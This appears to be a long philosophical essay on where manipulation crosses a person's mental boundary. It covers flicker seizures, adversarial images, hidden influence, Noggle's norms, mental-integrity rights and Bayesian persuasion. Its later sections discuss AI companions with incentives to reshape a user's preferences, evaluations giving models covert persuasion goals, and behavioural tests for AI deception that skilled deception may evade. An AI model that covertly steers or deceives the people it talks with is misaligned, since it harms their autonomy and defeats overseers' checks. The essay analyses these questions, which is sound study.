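The 1997 broadcast also raises a problem for this view. More than 12,000 children reportedly fell ill. Radford and Bartholomew argue in *Pokémon Contagion* that photosensitive epilepsy explains only a tiny fraction of the cases, and that the rest fit a diagnosis of epidemic hysteria set off by dramatic news reports about the real seizures. They infer this from the pattern of cases, and some news programmes showed the flashing clip again that evening, which makes the two causes harder to separate. But if they are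 right, ordinary reporting made many more children ill than the flicker did. Dalrymple's view implies that only the flicker crossed the boundary, because news that frightens children is well within the normal range.

Inputs can also overwhelm by quantity. Suppose a company answers a patient's question about a drug with 40,000 pages of accurate documents the day before she must decide whether to take it. Every page is normal, but she cannot read them all and will probably rely on the company's one-page summary. It is hard to say whether the delivery exceeds her operating conditions, because a reader's judgement gets worse gradually as the pile grows, whereas a seizure marks a definite point of failure. A model of typical people would also correctly predict that she skims.

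### Pictures built to fool machines

Engineers can calculate a slight change to the pixels of a photograph that makes an image-recognition program mistake an elephant for a clock. The change looks like meaningless noise to people. If it also shifted their judgements, it would be an abnormal input that influences people without their recognising what it does.

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether small changes to photographs could influence how 38 people classified them. Each photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer then chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed the changes to fool ten image-recognition networks at once, each with an added layer that imitated the blurring of the human eye. In the main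 comparison, no pixel changed by more than 32 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. As a control, the researchers flipped the pattern of changes upside down before adding it, so that the amount of noise stayed the same but the pattern no longer fit the picture. The changes influenced which category people chose.

A later paper from an overlapping team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), estimates that errors were 4 to 9 percentage points more common than with the upside-down control. Its experiment had the same number of people, the same categories and changes of the same size as the earlier one, so the two papers may well describe the same data and should not count as independent confirmations.

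People make mistakes when they see a picture for a fifteenth of a second, so Veerabadran and colleagues also ran three experiments without a time limit, each with nearly 400 participants. Participants saw two versions of one photograph side by side and picked the one that looked more like a cat, for example. In two of the experiments, the photograph didn't show the thing they were asked about. Pixel values were changed by between 2 and 16 steps. Someone unaffected by the changes would have a 50% chance of picking the version that the networks favoured. On average, participants picked it an estimated 53 to 55% of the time in one experiment and 55 to 57% of the time in the other two.

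These are small shifts in answers to a question with no right answer, and they do not show that anyone mistook an elephant for a clock. When participants had unlimited time to say whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, they were wrong 13.5% of the time with the changes and 8.9% with the control. Veerabadran and colleagues accept that the changes may have partly covered up useful detail. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports even weaker results for other images that fool machines. People's agreement with the machines varied greatly and seemed to come from guesses based on superficial features such as colour. With tighter controls, it fell almost to chance.

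Dalrymple's criterion can be applied to the side-by-side experiments. A model in which people respond only to what the photograph visibly shows would predict an even split. If the true split is 56 to 44, the gap is

0.56 × log₂(0.56 ÷ 0.5) + 0.44 × log₂(0.44 ÷ 0.5),

or about 0.01 bits per choice. Had the experimenters simply said "please pick the one on the left", most participants would presumably have done so, with no gap at all. The abnormal input counts as a crossing and barely affects the choice, while the ordinary request very nearly determines it.

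### What counts as normal

A model of typical human interaction has to be based on how people have behaved so far, and they have always flattered, frightened and lied to each other. A confidence trickster relies on his victim reacting as most people would, so if she hands over her savings, she does what the model predicted. The more reliably a trick works, the easier its effects are to predict. A criterion based on prediction error is therefore least likely to count the most reliable forms of manipulation as boundary crossings.

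The normal range also changes over time. Suppose artificial companions that talk with their users for five hours a day are rare this year. A model fitted to today's population might predict those users badly, so a companion that changes what a man values might count as crossing his boundary. If half the town has such a companion ten years later, a newly fitted model will predict the change easily, and the same influence on the man would no longer count as a crossing. Dalrymple similarly concludes that more concrete made no difference to the man who was already a prisoner. A persuader could exploit this shift by increasing the pressure a little each year.

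Fixing the model at a certain date could prevent this, but a model fixed in 1890 would have classified cinema as an assault. The flicker limits avoid the problem because researchers tie them to seizures and abnormal brain responses, regardless of how much flashing is usual on television. To set a similar limit for persuasion, someone would have to specify the mental equivalent of a seizure.

A superior persuader might not need abnormal inputs. Dalrymple says that ordinary speech does not cross the boundary, but his criterion, taken literally, can imply that it does. Suppose a juror is equally likely to vote either way. A persuader tosses a coin to decide which verdict he wants, chats with the juror in unremarkable sentences, and gets the chosen verdict 95 times in 100. A rough model of typical listeners, given only the conversation, still predicts an even chance, so its error is 1 bit. The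 unrestricted model can also use the persuader's goal, which reduces its error to about 0.29 bits. The gap is about 0.71 bits, so by this criterion the persuader has pierced the boundary.

This result is more promising than the verdicts suggest, but it is fragile. A teacher who tosses a coin to choose which of two theorems her class will understand by Friday, and then teaches it well, could produce a similar gap if the model of her pupils is rough enough. The gap also exists only while the model of the listener is worse than the persuader's own. An overseer who learned exactly how the persuader's sentences work could predict the juror's vote from the sentences alone, which would close the gap without making the juror any safer. In his exchange with Dalrymple, Lakin similarly says that the boundaries abstraction "falls apart" for anyone with a detailed scan of a person's brain and the means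 to simulate it.

### The virus and the nutrient

A cell can let in both a virus and a nutrient. Lakin's puzzle was how to distinguish the two without mentioning what the cell prefers.

Dalrymple's criterion seems to distinguish a virus entering a cell from sugar entering it. A simple model of a healthy cell predicts that it will break down what it takes in and use the parts. This prediction holds for sugar. After a virus enters, however, the cell starts making copies of the virus and may burst. An unrestricted model that can use the fact that the particle outside was a virus predicts this much better, which opens a gap between the two models' accuracy that doesn't appear with sugar.

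But the result depends on using a model of a healthy cell. In a badly infected tissue, the typical cell contains a virus, and a model fitted to typical cells would predict quite well, from a particle at the membrane, that the virus will be copied and the cell will burst. To get the intended answer, the modeller has to leave infected cells out of the data, which requires already knowing that infection is bad for cells. Biologists rarely disagree about that for bacteria and viruses, but someone modelling people would have to leave out everyone whom others had manipulated, and would need a separate account of manipulation to identify them.

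## The view that influence crosses when it gets round a person's reasoning

Many philosophers define manipulation by what happens to a person's reasoning. On their view, information is welcome when it gives someone reasons to weigh, but it crosses her boundary when it gets round her reasoning or spoils it. The friend who phones about the bridge gives the driver a fact that bears on her choice of road, and she makes the choice. If a hypnotist could make her turn left whenever a bell rang, she might end up on the same road without having chosen it.

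A boundary around reasoning would not rule out every wrong people can do with words. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, point out that coercion leaves the victim's power to decide intact. The threat works only if a man with a gun to his head understands that he has only one acceptable option. Some people refuse even then, as did Germans who would not give up their Jewish neighbours to the Nazis. This view covers only influence that interferes with how people make up their minds, so threats need a separate rule.

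### Bypassing reason

On the most literal version of this view, an influence crosses the boundary if it changes what someone does without involving their deliberation. The usual example is a message shown on a cinema screen too briefly to notice, which makes people buy a drink. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), popular accounts almost certainly exaggerate the effects of such messages, hypnosis and conditioning, but all three would be clear cases of manipulation if they worked as described.

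But very little of what people ordinarily call manipulation is like this. Someone who sulks until he gets his way needs the other person to notice the sulking and draw a conclusion from it. A swindler who shows an investor forged accounts relies on her to read them and add them up correctly, and she might have kept her money if she had been less careful.

The definition can be loosened to cover any non-rational influence on a decision. The philosopher Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". But the looser definition condemns too much. Suppose a charity shows a woman a photograph of a starving child. She has already read how many people the famine has killed, so she learns almost nothing new from the picture, but she cries and sends money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives similar examples, such as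 graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. It adds that dressing up for a job interview is also an attempt at non-rational influence, since one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like.

A defender can reply that emotions are often a way of grasping reasons. The woman knew the death toll without taking in what it meant, and her distress is a fitting response to a famine. This reply seems right, but once some appeals to emotion count as rational, the defender has to specify which ones, and that is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

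Some recent accounts therefore drop the idea of bypassing. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator exploits his target's ability to respond to reasons so that she responds badly. That describes the swindler well, but it is hard to say which reasons count. A gambler who gets an offer late at night may want the excitement, but he may also have promised his wife to stop and be unable to afford the loss. An offer that appeals to his wish for excitement helps him respond to that reason and neglect the other two.

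### Hidden influence

Susser and colleagues think that manipulation depends on a lack of awareness, and that someone can be influenced irrationally without being manipulated. They define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". An influence is hidden if the person isn't conscious of it, or if it defeats the assumptions she normally relies on to work out what others are doing. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people decide, and the worst of them target the weaknesses of a particular person, but in *Online Manipulation* only hiddenness is strictly necessary. A shorter definition in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* also includes exploiting weaknesses.

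They explain the idea with two stories about a man who loves martinis and ought not to drink. In one, his friends parade fine martinis in front of him because they don't want to drink alone. He sees what they are doing, struggles with himself and gives in. On the hidden-influence account, they have not manipulated him, because he knew about the pressure and could weigh it like any other consideration. In the other story, different friends hear that he plans an evening of drinking. They know he worries about his weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where he is likely to see them. He reads the articles, suspects nothing and stays sober, which he agrees is the better choice. By the same account, these friends have manipulated him, because they secretly steered his decision.

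The second verdict is hard to accept as a rule about boundaries, because the man read relevant information, thought about it and acted on it. He might be annoyed to learn of the plan, but many people would consider it tactful.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that anyone can say what has to be in the open. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because an ordinary smoker can guess that health officials want to put him off smoking by informing and disgusting him. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to turn smokers into drinkers, the influence would be hidden, and the public would rightly feel manipulated.

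This answer is a problem for anyone who wants outsiders to be able to check for violations. The pictures on the packets, the smoker's disgust and his decision to quit are the same with or without the bribe. An investigator could not detect the bribe by measuring what reached him or what it did inside his head, and would have to examine the officials' bank accounts instead.

The best-known counterexample is the open guilt trip. A mother sighs to her grown son that she will be alone again at Christmas, and he knows what she is doing. Anne Barnhill and others regard even blatant guilt trips as manipulative. Susser and colleagues reply that if the son cannot resist, she has coerced him, and if he can resist but doesn't, he has acted on a bad reason.

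Neither description fits very well. The mother has threatened nothing and taken away no option, so calling it coercion is a stretch, even if her son feels unable to refuse. And if he gives in to a bad reason, it still matters that she supplied it and expected it to work. A better reply might be that such guilt trips are only partly open. The son sees that his mother wants a visit, but he may not see that he feels far guiltier than he should. If so, the excessive guilt is what makes the guilt trip wrong, and a definition could refer to that directly.

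### Standards for beliefs, desires and emotions

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation, which is among the most influential, starts from the idea that mental states can be better or worse by standards of their own. Beliefs should be true, and desires should be for things the person has reason to want. Emotions should suit the situation, and people should pay most attention to what matters most for the choice in front of them. Noggle defines manipulative action as "the attempt to get someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions to violate these norms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

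So the mother manipulates her son if she tries to make him feel guiltier than he should, even if she does it openly. If he has neglected her, he should feel some guilt, and she is only pointing that out. The charity's photograph isn't manipulative either, because distress is a fitting response to a famine. Shakespeare's Iago clearly manipulates Othello, since he gives him false beliefs and unfounded suspicions and jealousy.

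The true but selected facts are a harder test, because no single report falls short of any standard. Suppose the voter assumes that each report is a random pick from the news about these power stations, and that half of that news concerns accidents if the stations are dangerous but only a tenth does if they are safe. Each accident report then multiplies her odds that they are dangerous by five. If she starts with even odds, she reaches 125 to 1 after three reports and about 244 million to 1 after twelve.

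In fact the group would have sent her twelve accident reports either way, as long as twelve accidents had happened somewhere. The correct multiplier for each report is 1, so her odds should not have moved. She reasons correctly from true reports, but she wrongly assumes that they were a fair sample.

If bypassing is taken literally, then, the campaign does not cross a boundary. It does count as hidden influence, because it defeats an assumption people usually rely on. It also meets Noggle's definition if the group is trying to give her a false belief about the danger, or to focus her attention on accidents at the expense of everything else. Susser and colleagues likewise say that the truth can be used to control decisions. In one of their examples, Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, hoping that the other 10% would follow. Although the statement was true, they think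 it may have been manipulative, depending on how the state put it, because its purpose may have been hidden.

The pressure group might protest that everybody has to select, but having to leave something out does not excuse leaving out everything reassuring. Some selection is unavoidable, since even a surgeon who gives both an operation's 90% survival rate and its 10% fatality rate has to put one first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers are bound to bump into each other, but that does not entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes.

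The two accounts would disagree if the group disclosed what it was doing. If it announced that it opposed the stations and sent only bad news, nothing would be hidden, and an ideal reasoner would ignore the reports. But real people give too much weight to what they can easily recall, so the voter might still become frightened. On the hidden-influence account she could not complain of manipulation, but on Noggle's she could if the group was counting on this bias to frighten her.

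Whether influence counts as manipulation depends partly on whose standards apply. For Noggle in 1996, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of the standards that the manipulator himself accepts, which is why Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, classes the account as centred on the influencer. If the pressure group sincerely believes that the stations are a menace, it is trying to give the voter what it considers a true belief and does not manipulate her, whereas a cynical group that sent identical letters would. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, use objective standards and ask whether the belief is actually false or the fear actually excessive. The group's sincerity then makes no difference, but someone has to decide which beliefs are true and which fears are justified, a job that supporters of a boundary at the senses wanted to avoid giving to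 any official.

Pressure is a problem for both variants. A teenager who nags for a new phone need not cause any false belief or unfitting emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended his account to say that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake, and that under pressure the mistake is an akratic choice, one that goes against the person's own better judgement. Some parents who give in to nagging do choose that way. Others sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the price of a phone, and it is hard to see what mistake they have made. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Michael Klenk grants that the earlier account escapes the counterexamples to its rivals but argues that it "fails where it matters most". He prefers to define manipulation by the influencer's lack of care about whether their methods reveal reasons.

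Perhaps no single definition will cover every case. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, with typical features but no essential ones. An influence can have more or fewer of these features, such as exploiting a weakness, being hard to see through, or having effects that the target doesn't want. On his account there are clear cases at each end and no sharp line between them. That would matter little to moral philosophy, but it would be a serious problem for anyone who wants to tell a machine where the boundary lies, because they would have to choose a cut-off.

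### A right over one's own mind

Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not wrong in itself, and is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. A right over one's own mind is an obvious candidate, but lawyers and philosophers disagree about what such a right would protect.

Medical law recognises a right to bodily integrity, which is why a surgeon needs a patient's consent before operating. In 2014 the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel proposed a parallel right to mental self-determination. As Douglas and Forsberg (2021) describe it, the right would include freedom from "mental manipulations" and from severe interference by the state or other people.

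Bublitz and Merkel distinguish direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, from indirect ones that pass through perception and thought. They argue that direct interventions bypass a person's psychological capacities, so she has less control over the resulting states, and those states reflect less of who she is. Bublitz returned to the distinction in *Why Means Matter*, which treats indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their external senses. He tries to defend the distinction without relying on a crude split between mind and brain, or on the idea that some interventions are more natural than others.

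Critch's definition draws almost the same line. Critch's reasons for it concern measurement and agreement, and Bublitz and Merkel add a moral reason: a listener can doubt what she hears, ask a question or leave, but she can't use reasoning to resist a sedative. Bublitz and Merkel don't treat everything on the permitted side of the line as harmless, since their proposed right also covers manipulation. Mendlow (2018) describes mental integrity more narrowly, as freedom from the "direct and forcible manipulation" of one's mind, and this right fits the senses more closely.

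The flicker shows that the distinction between direct and indirect interventions can be drawn in two ways. A viewer perceives the flashes through his eyes, so they are indirect by the definition in *Why Means Matter*. Yet they act on his visual cortex without engaging any psychological capacity, which was the objection to direct interventions. Whether an influence engages such a capacity seems the better test for a boundary, but that test no longer depends on the route the influence takes.

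According to the philosopher Neil Levy's parity principle, the moral status of an intervention in someone's mind depends on how it affects the person, not on the means in themselves. Suppose one salesman sprays a hormone that makes customers more trusting, and another has practised a smile and a tone of voice that make them just as trusting and are no easier to notice or resist. By Levy's principle, the two methods are morally equivalent. A boundary at the senses would be arbitrary, because it would forbid the spray but permit the smile.

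One of Levy's arguments uses the extended mind thesis, the claim that mental states can extend beyond the skull. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he reasons that if a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, interventions in the brain cannot be especially problematic just because they are internal. *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014) rejects the version of parity that rests on this thesis and substantially modifies Levy's other version. But parity may not need the thesis. *extended mind control* (2006) reports a remark by David Chalmers, who co-proposed the thesis, that one could simply accept that outside causes act on the mind and then worry about them as much as about direct manipulation of the brain, since both are means to the same end. The post also criticises people for fearing mind-control devices while ignoring the far more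 advanced research on manipulation by marketers and social psychologists.

In a talk replying to Bublitz and Merkel, Levy argues that indirect influences, which people process psychologically, can damage their control just as much as direct interventions can, and that some direct interventions are harmless. A cup of coffee is a plausible example. He also argues that indirect influences threaten autonomy far more often and more deeply than direct ones, so the distinction is not even a useful rule of thumb.

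The argument from frequency is weaker than the rest. People have vastly more conversations than brain implants, so conversation could do more harm in total even if each implant were much riskier than each conversation. Cars kill more people than wingsuits do, but it is still sensible to be more nervous about a wingsuit. Levy's main point still holds. If direct interventions are worse because they leave a person with less control, then control is what matters, and the route an influence takes is only evidence of how much control the person has. The strength of that evidence depends on who is talking. A customer who can answer back to an ordinary salesman has a good deal of control, but she would have much less with a superior persuader who had anticipated all her answers.

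Parity can also be used to argue against its supporters. Levy has defended nudges against the charge that they fail to give people reasons. Thomas Douglas's reply, *If Nudges Treat Their Targets as Rational Agents, Nonconsensual Neurointerventions Can Too*, states its conclusion in its title. Anyone who finds that conclusion alarming has a reason to re-examine Levy's defence.

Douglas's *Protecting Minds* (2026) defends a right against some actions that alter people's mental states through processes "insensitive to the reasons that bear on the alteration". The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New open access book 'Protecting Minds'* (2026) adds that the alteration has to be significant. This proposal neither draws the line at the senses nor treats all influences with the same effects alike. Altering someone's brain without consent is the most obvious infringement, but some influences that arrive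 through the senses also qualify, including subliminal images and loot boxes (packages of random prizes in computer games). Loot boxes condition players to keep opening them by giving prizes unpredictably, and players might continue even if the prizes weren't worth having.

This view can draw a boundary between two signals that both reach the brain through the eyes, which Critch's definition could not. It is still unclear how much of the process has to be sensitive to reasons. The voter's mind responds quite reasonably to the reports, and different reports would have changed her differently. But if the power stations had been ten times safer, the group would still have found some accidents and sent much the same letters, and she would have become just as afraid. The process that produces her fear is therefore sensitive to reasons if it is taken to start with the letters, but not if it is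 taken to start with the power stations, and whether the campaign crosses the boundary depends on which starting point one chooses.

*The Right to Mental Autonomy* goes further than Douglas. It treats the right as a right to form attitudes in light of reasons, and so excludes all non-rational interventions, including advertising and nudges that don't give reasons. This would protect both the gambler and the game player. It would also seem to rule out wearing a suit to an interview, unless looking smart gives the employer some kind of reason.

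Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and Peter Ubel object to a right to mental integrity. They argue that it is superfluous, because more familiar rights already provide the same protection, and that it would demand too much, because people have no general duty to refrain from influencing each other's minds. Aas responds by comparing mental integrity with the integrity of bodies, territories and data. The comparison helps answer the second objection, because people brush against strangers on a crowded pavement without violating anyone's body, and a right over the mind could allow small intrusions too. Supporters of the right still have to say which intrusions are small, and the mind has no visible boundary like the skin to start from.

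### Definitions for testing AI systems

Researchers who test AI systems need a definition they can apply to thousands of conversations, and they have mostly borrowed one from this literature. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat manipulation as the harmful subset of persuasion. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and it succeeds only if the evidence withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the listener's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

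The researchers separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever a system manipulates someone, even if she ignores it, because manipulation disrespects her ability to decide for herself. Outcome harm occurs only if her beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for her. (The European Union's AI Act ties its ban on manipulative techniques to significant harm.) The researchers estimate process harm by counting how often a model uses manipulative cues, and outcome harm by comparing changes in people's beliefs and actions with those in a control group.

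The definition cites both Susser and colleagues and Noggle, whose accounts conflict over the open guilt trip and the disclosed campaign. The choice between these accounts also matters for the experiments. In one condition, researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. On the hidden-influence account, the concealed goal may be enough to make a conversation manipulative, even if the model uses none of the listed cues. The control group read information cards that the researchers had selected to favour one side. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of one-sided selection, because everyone gets some of it.

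Akbulut and colleagues call their second measurement persuasive efficacy, not manipulative efficacy, because a person who changes her mind after a conversation may have responded to good arguments, manipulative cues or both. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also says that harmful manipulation is hard to separate from legitimate influence. Better instruments would help only partly, because the philosophers who wrote the definitions disagree about some cases even when all the facts are known.

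### How the view handles the five cases

The table applies the literal version of bypassing, the hidden-influence account and Noggle's 1996 account to each case.

| Case | Bypasses reasoning? | Hidden influence? | Attempt to make someone fall short? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's warning | No | No | No |
| Horn or flicker | Yes | No, since it does not work by steering a decision | No, unless the aim is also to cause panic |
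| Timed advertisement | No | Yes, if he doesn't know why it came at that hour | Yes, if the company thinks he has reason to refuse |
| Selected facts | No | Yes, unless the group discloses the selection | Yes, unless the group believes the stations are that dangerous |
| Companion | Partly, if it works by conditioning | Yes, if he doesn't notice the steering | Depends on what he has reason to value |

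Under all three accounts, the friend does not cross a boundary. The horn and the flicker cross one only under the literal version of bypassing, and for a reason that has little to do with manipulation. Hearing loss and seizures are injuries, and a person can suffer them without making any decision. Someone who adopts one of the other two accounts would need a separate rule for bodily harm.

This view works best for the advertisement, which the previous two views allowed. In a similar case, an Australian newspaper reported in 2017 on a leaked Facebook document about working out when teenagers as young as fourteen felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure", so that advertisers could reach them at those moments. Facebook called the report misleading and said the tools were not for targeting advertisements. As the newspaper described it, the practice was hidden, exploited a weakness and targeted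 individuals, and Susser and colleagues regard it as the clearest of their three main examples of manipulation. The betting company does the same to its customer with an entirely accurate offer. If he worked out why the offers came at midnight, the influence would no longer be hidden, though he might be just as likely to bet. On Noggle's account, the company would still be at fault if it knew he had good reason to refuse.

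The companion is the hardest case. Its warmth towards some interests and silence about others can work as a reward, and the man may drift towards new interests without considering whether they are better. By Douglas's test, this process looks insensitive to reasons. But human friends influence each other in much the same way, and most of them have no hidden plan. If the companion instead argued openly for every change and the man weighed each argument carefully, the influence would not count as a crossing on any of the three accounts, however little of his earlier character remained.

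Noggle's standards should help here because they apply to desires as well as beliefs, but using them requires deciding what the man has reason to want. By the standard of his original loyalties, the companion has taught him to want the wrong things, but the same change is an improvement if we judge it by the values he has now.

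## The view that influence crosses when it is chosen to steer the person

Every letter the pressure group sends the voter is accurate, so an inspector who checked the letters might find nothing wrong. He would have to look at how the group chose them, because it would have sent much the same letters if the power stations had been far safer.

This view judges an influence by how the sender selected it. An input is suspect if the sender picked it for its effect on the receiver and would have picked it whether or not it informed them. The channel doesn't matter, and a true message can be as suspect as a false one. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tells another person about recent plane crashes to keep them from flying. The crashes happened, but the speaker would presumably have mentioned them however safe flying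 was. On this view, an engineer who mentioned the same crashes because she had found a fault in the model of aircraft involved would have done nothing wrong.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues ask when an AI system manipulates people without its designers intending it to. They sort existing definitions of manipulation by four components and explain how one might check for each, but do not settle on one of their own.

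A system has an incentive to do something if doing it increases the reward the system receives in training. Researchers can look for incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows the system's decisions, what they affect and what determines the reward. If a path from a decision to the reward runs through a person's beliefs or preferences, changing the person is one way to increase the reward.

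Suppose a companion program earns a point for every minute a man talks to it. He will talk for 10 minutes a day about chess or 2 about celebrity gossip, but after 30 days of gossip he would be hooked and talk about it for 30 minutes a day. A program that maximizes only today's points will choose chess. Over a year, however, chess earns 3,650 points and gossip earns 10,110, so a program that maximizes the year's total has an incentive to change what he likes. As Carroll and colleagues point out, a recommender system can't addict anyone in a single step, and planning over a longer period gives it more opportunities to do so.

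An incentive doesn't prove that the system acts on it, because the system may have had too little data or training to find the strategy. Intent is meant to fill this gap. On this view, a system intends a behaviour if it makes sense to describe the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour will affect some goal. This doesn't assume that the system has a mind. Researchers could test for intent by changing how the system's actions affect people and seeing whether it adapts. If compliments stop keeping the man in conversation and the program switches to whatever does, it seems to have been planning to keep him there. Researchers have not agreed on how much adaptation is enough to show intent.

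Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, much as in the hidden-influence account. Asking them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand the system and the question can prompt them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) applies incentive, intent and covertness to the Act's phrase "purposefully manipulative". It accepts covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns that relying on it sometimes backfires.

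Whether a system has harmed someone depends on how they would have fared otherwise. The person's starting state is a poor baseline, since people change anyway and a good news service changes them for the better. Some researchers instead estimate how the person would have changed without the system, but for a recommender it is unclear what "without" means. Users might have seen random posts, the newest posts or a rival's selection, and choosing one of these as the baseline already involves a judgement about which influences are acceptable.

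Leaving out a component can also make the definition too broad. Without intent, it would cover a program that did something manipulative once while trying actions at random. Without harm, it might cover a tutoring program that chooses maths exercises for their effect on what pupils believe, even though changing those beliefs is the program's purpose.

Researchers who need numbers often measure something easier, such as how far beliefs shift. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards a hidden objective, and uses shifts in users' beliefs to test a warning interface. This is a reasonable test of whether the interface reduces an influence already known to be manipulative. The size of the shift can't identify manipulation by itself, because the friend who rings about the bridge also changes beliefs a lot.

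### Deception as a move in a game

In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023) try to define belief and intention entirely by how agents would behave if things were different. A structural causal game is a diagram of what each player sees, decides and wants, with probabilities attached.

In the main example, a commander is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise. He knows which he is, but his opponent does not. The commander can defend or retreat. He gets 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack. He also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The opponent wants to attack only a weak commander. In one equilibrium, the commander always defends, and the opponent attacks only if the commander retreats. A weak commander gets 2 points by defending, but would get only 1 by retreating because the opponent would attack.

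On their definition, the weak commander deceives his opponent if he intends to bring about the opponent's decision, the opponent believes something false, and the commander does not believe it himself. Each part has a behavioural check:

- The opponent believes the commander is strong, because it acts as it would if it knew he was strong, and would have acted differently had it known he was weak.
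- The commander intends to prevent the attack, because if the opponent were certain to hold off anyway, a weak commander would retreat and collect 3 points.
- The commander does not believe he is strong, because he would defend either way.

The definition excludes innocent mistakes. If a submarine crew honestly reports the position of a minefield to another submarine and noise garbles the message, the crew has not deceived anyone. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99 times in 100 does not deceive anyone either by mistakenly calling an out ball in.

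The pressure group and the friend both intend to change what someone does, but they differ in how they would have acted if the facts had been different. The friend would not have rung the driver if she had been certain to take the other road, so by the commander's test he intends to change her route. But he would also not have rung if the bridge had been standing, whereas the group would have kept writing about accidents even if the stations were very safe.

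This is easier to check in a machine than in a person. Engineers can run a program repeatedly with the same listener, change the program's information about the bridge, and see whether its message changes. An investigator studying a human sender has to rely on documents and testimony. Even for machines, Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal beliefs and intentions. In *Defining Strategic Deception*, Thormann (2026) argues that behavioural definitions do not consistently distinguish deception from error, and that skilled deception may look identical to honesty from outside. He would therefore also examine a system's internal mechanisms.

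### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), the best-known mathematical study of steering by selection, assumes a listener who reasons perfectly and a speaker who cannot lie. In its main example, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. She wants to give the right verdict and will convict if the probability of guilt reaches 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses what kind of investigation to run but must by law report the full result.

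If he ran a test that always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of the time. He does better with a test that always flags the guilty and also flags three in seven of the innocent. Of 100 defendants, it flags all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. For a flagged defendant, the judge's probability of guilt, by Bayes's rule, is

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5,

which is just enough to convict. (The model assumes that the judge settles ties in the prosecutor's favour.) She therefore convicts 60 defendants out of 100, half of them innocent, and she knows that he designed the test to produce as many convictions as possible. He could not safely have made it any looser. If it flagged four in seven of the innocent, a flagged defendant would be only 43% likely to be guilty, and she would acquit everyone.

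The prosecutor gives the judge true information, but only the prosecutor benefits from it. If the judge had acquitted everyone without an investigation, she would have been right about the 70 innocent defendants. With the investigation, she is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, which is also 70.

Her beliefs have not moved on average. She ends up at 50% in 60 cases out of 100 and at zero in the other 40, and

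0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3.

The same holds for any test she understands, because if she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. So if the judge starts at probability p and convicts at threshold t, the prosecutor cannot get her to convict more often than p ÷ t. Here the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. If she had thought guilt only 1% likely, no test could make her convict more than 2% of the time.

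The limit fixes the average of the judge's beliefs but not how they spread around it, and the prosecutor exploits that freedom. He chooses a test that leaves her belief in guilt just above the threshold for conviction for some defendants and far below it for the rest. If she instead imposed a fine in proportion to her belief in guilt, the average fine would be the same whatever test he chose, and he would gain nothing. Persuaders of this kind benefit from all-or-nothing decisions, such as whether to convict, buy or marry. The limit covers only beliefs, since the model does not let the prosecutor alter what the judge wants, so it does not restrict the companion who changes a man's values.

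### What the example assumes

The prosecutor commits himself to a test before he knows its result, and he cannot hide the result afterwards. Kamenica and Gentzkow think these conditions often roughly hold. In *Brady v. Maryland*, for instance, the United States Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender who can't commit in this way gains no more than one who can, so the 60% is the maximum in their setting. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies partial commitment, using the example of a central bank that sometimes publishes whatever message a political leader chooses. The firm reading the message can't tell when this has happened.

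The judge also knows how the test works, whereas the voter doesn't know how the pressure group picks its letters. The three reports took her from even odds to 125 to 1, or over 99%, and would have done so whether the stations were dangerous or safe, so her average belief across the two possibilities rises too. The rule that beliefs cannot move on average protects only people who understand how a message came to reach them.

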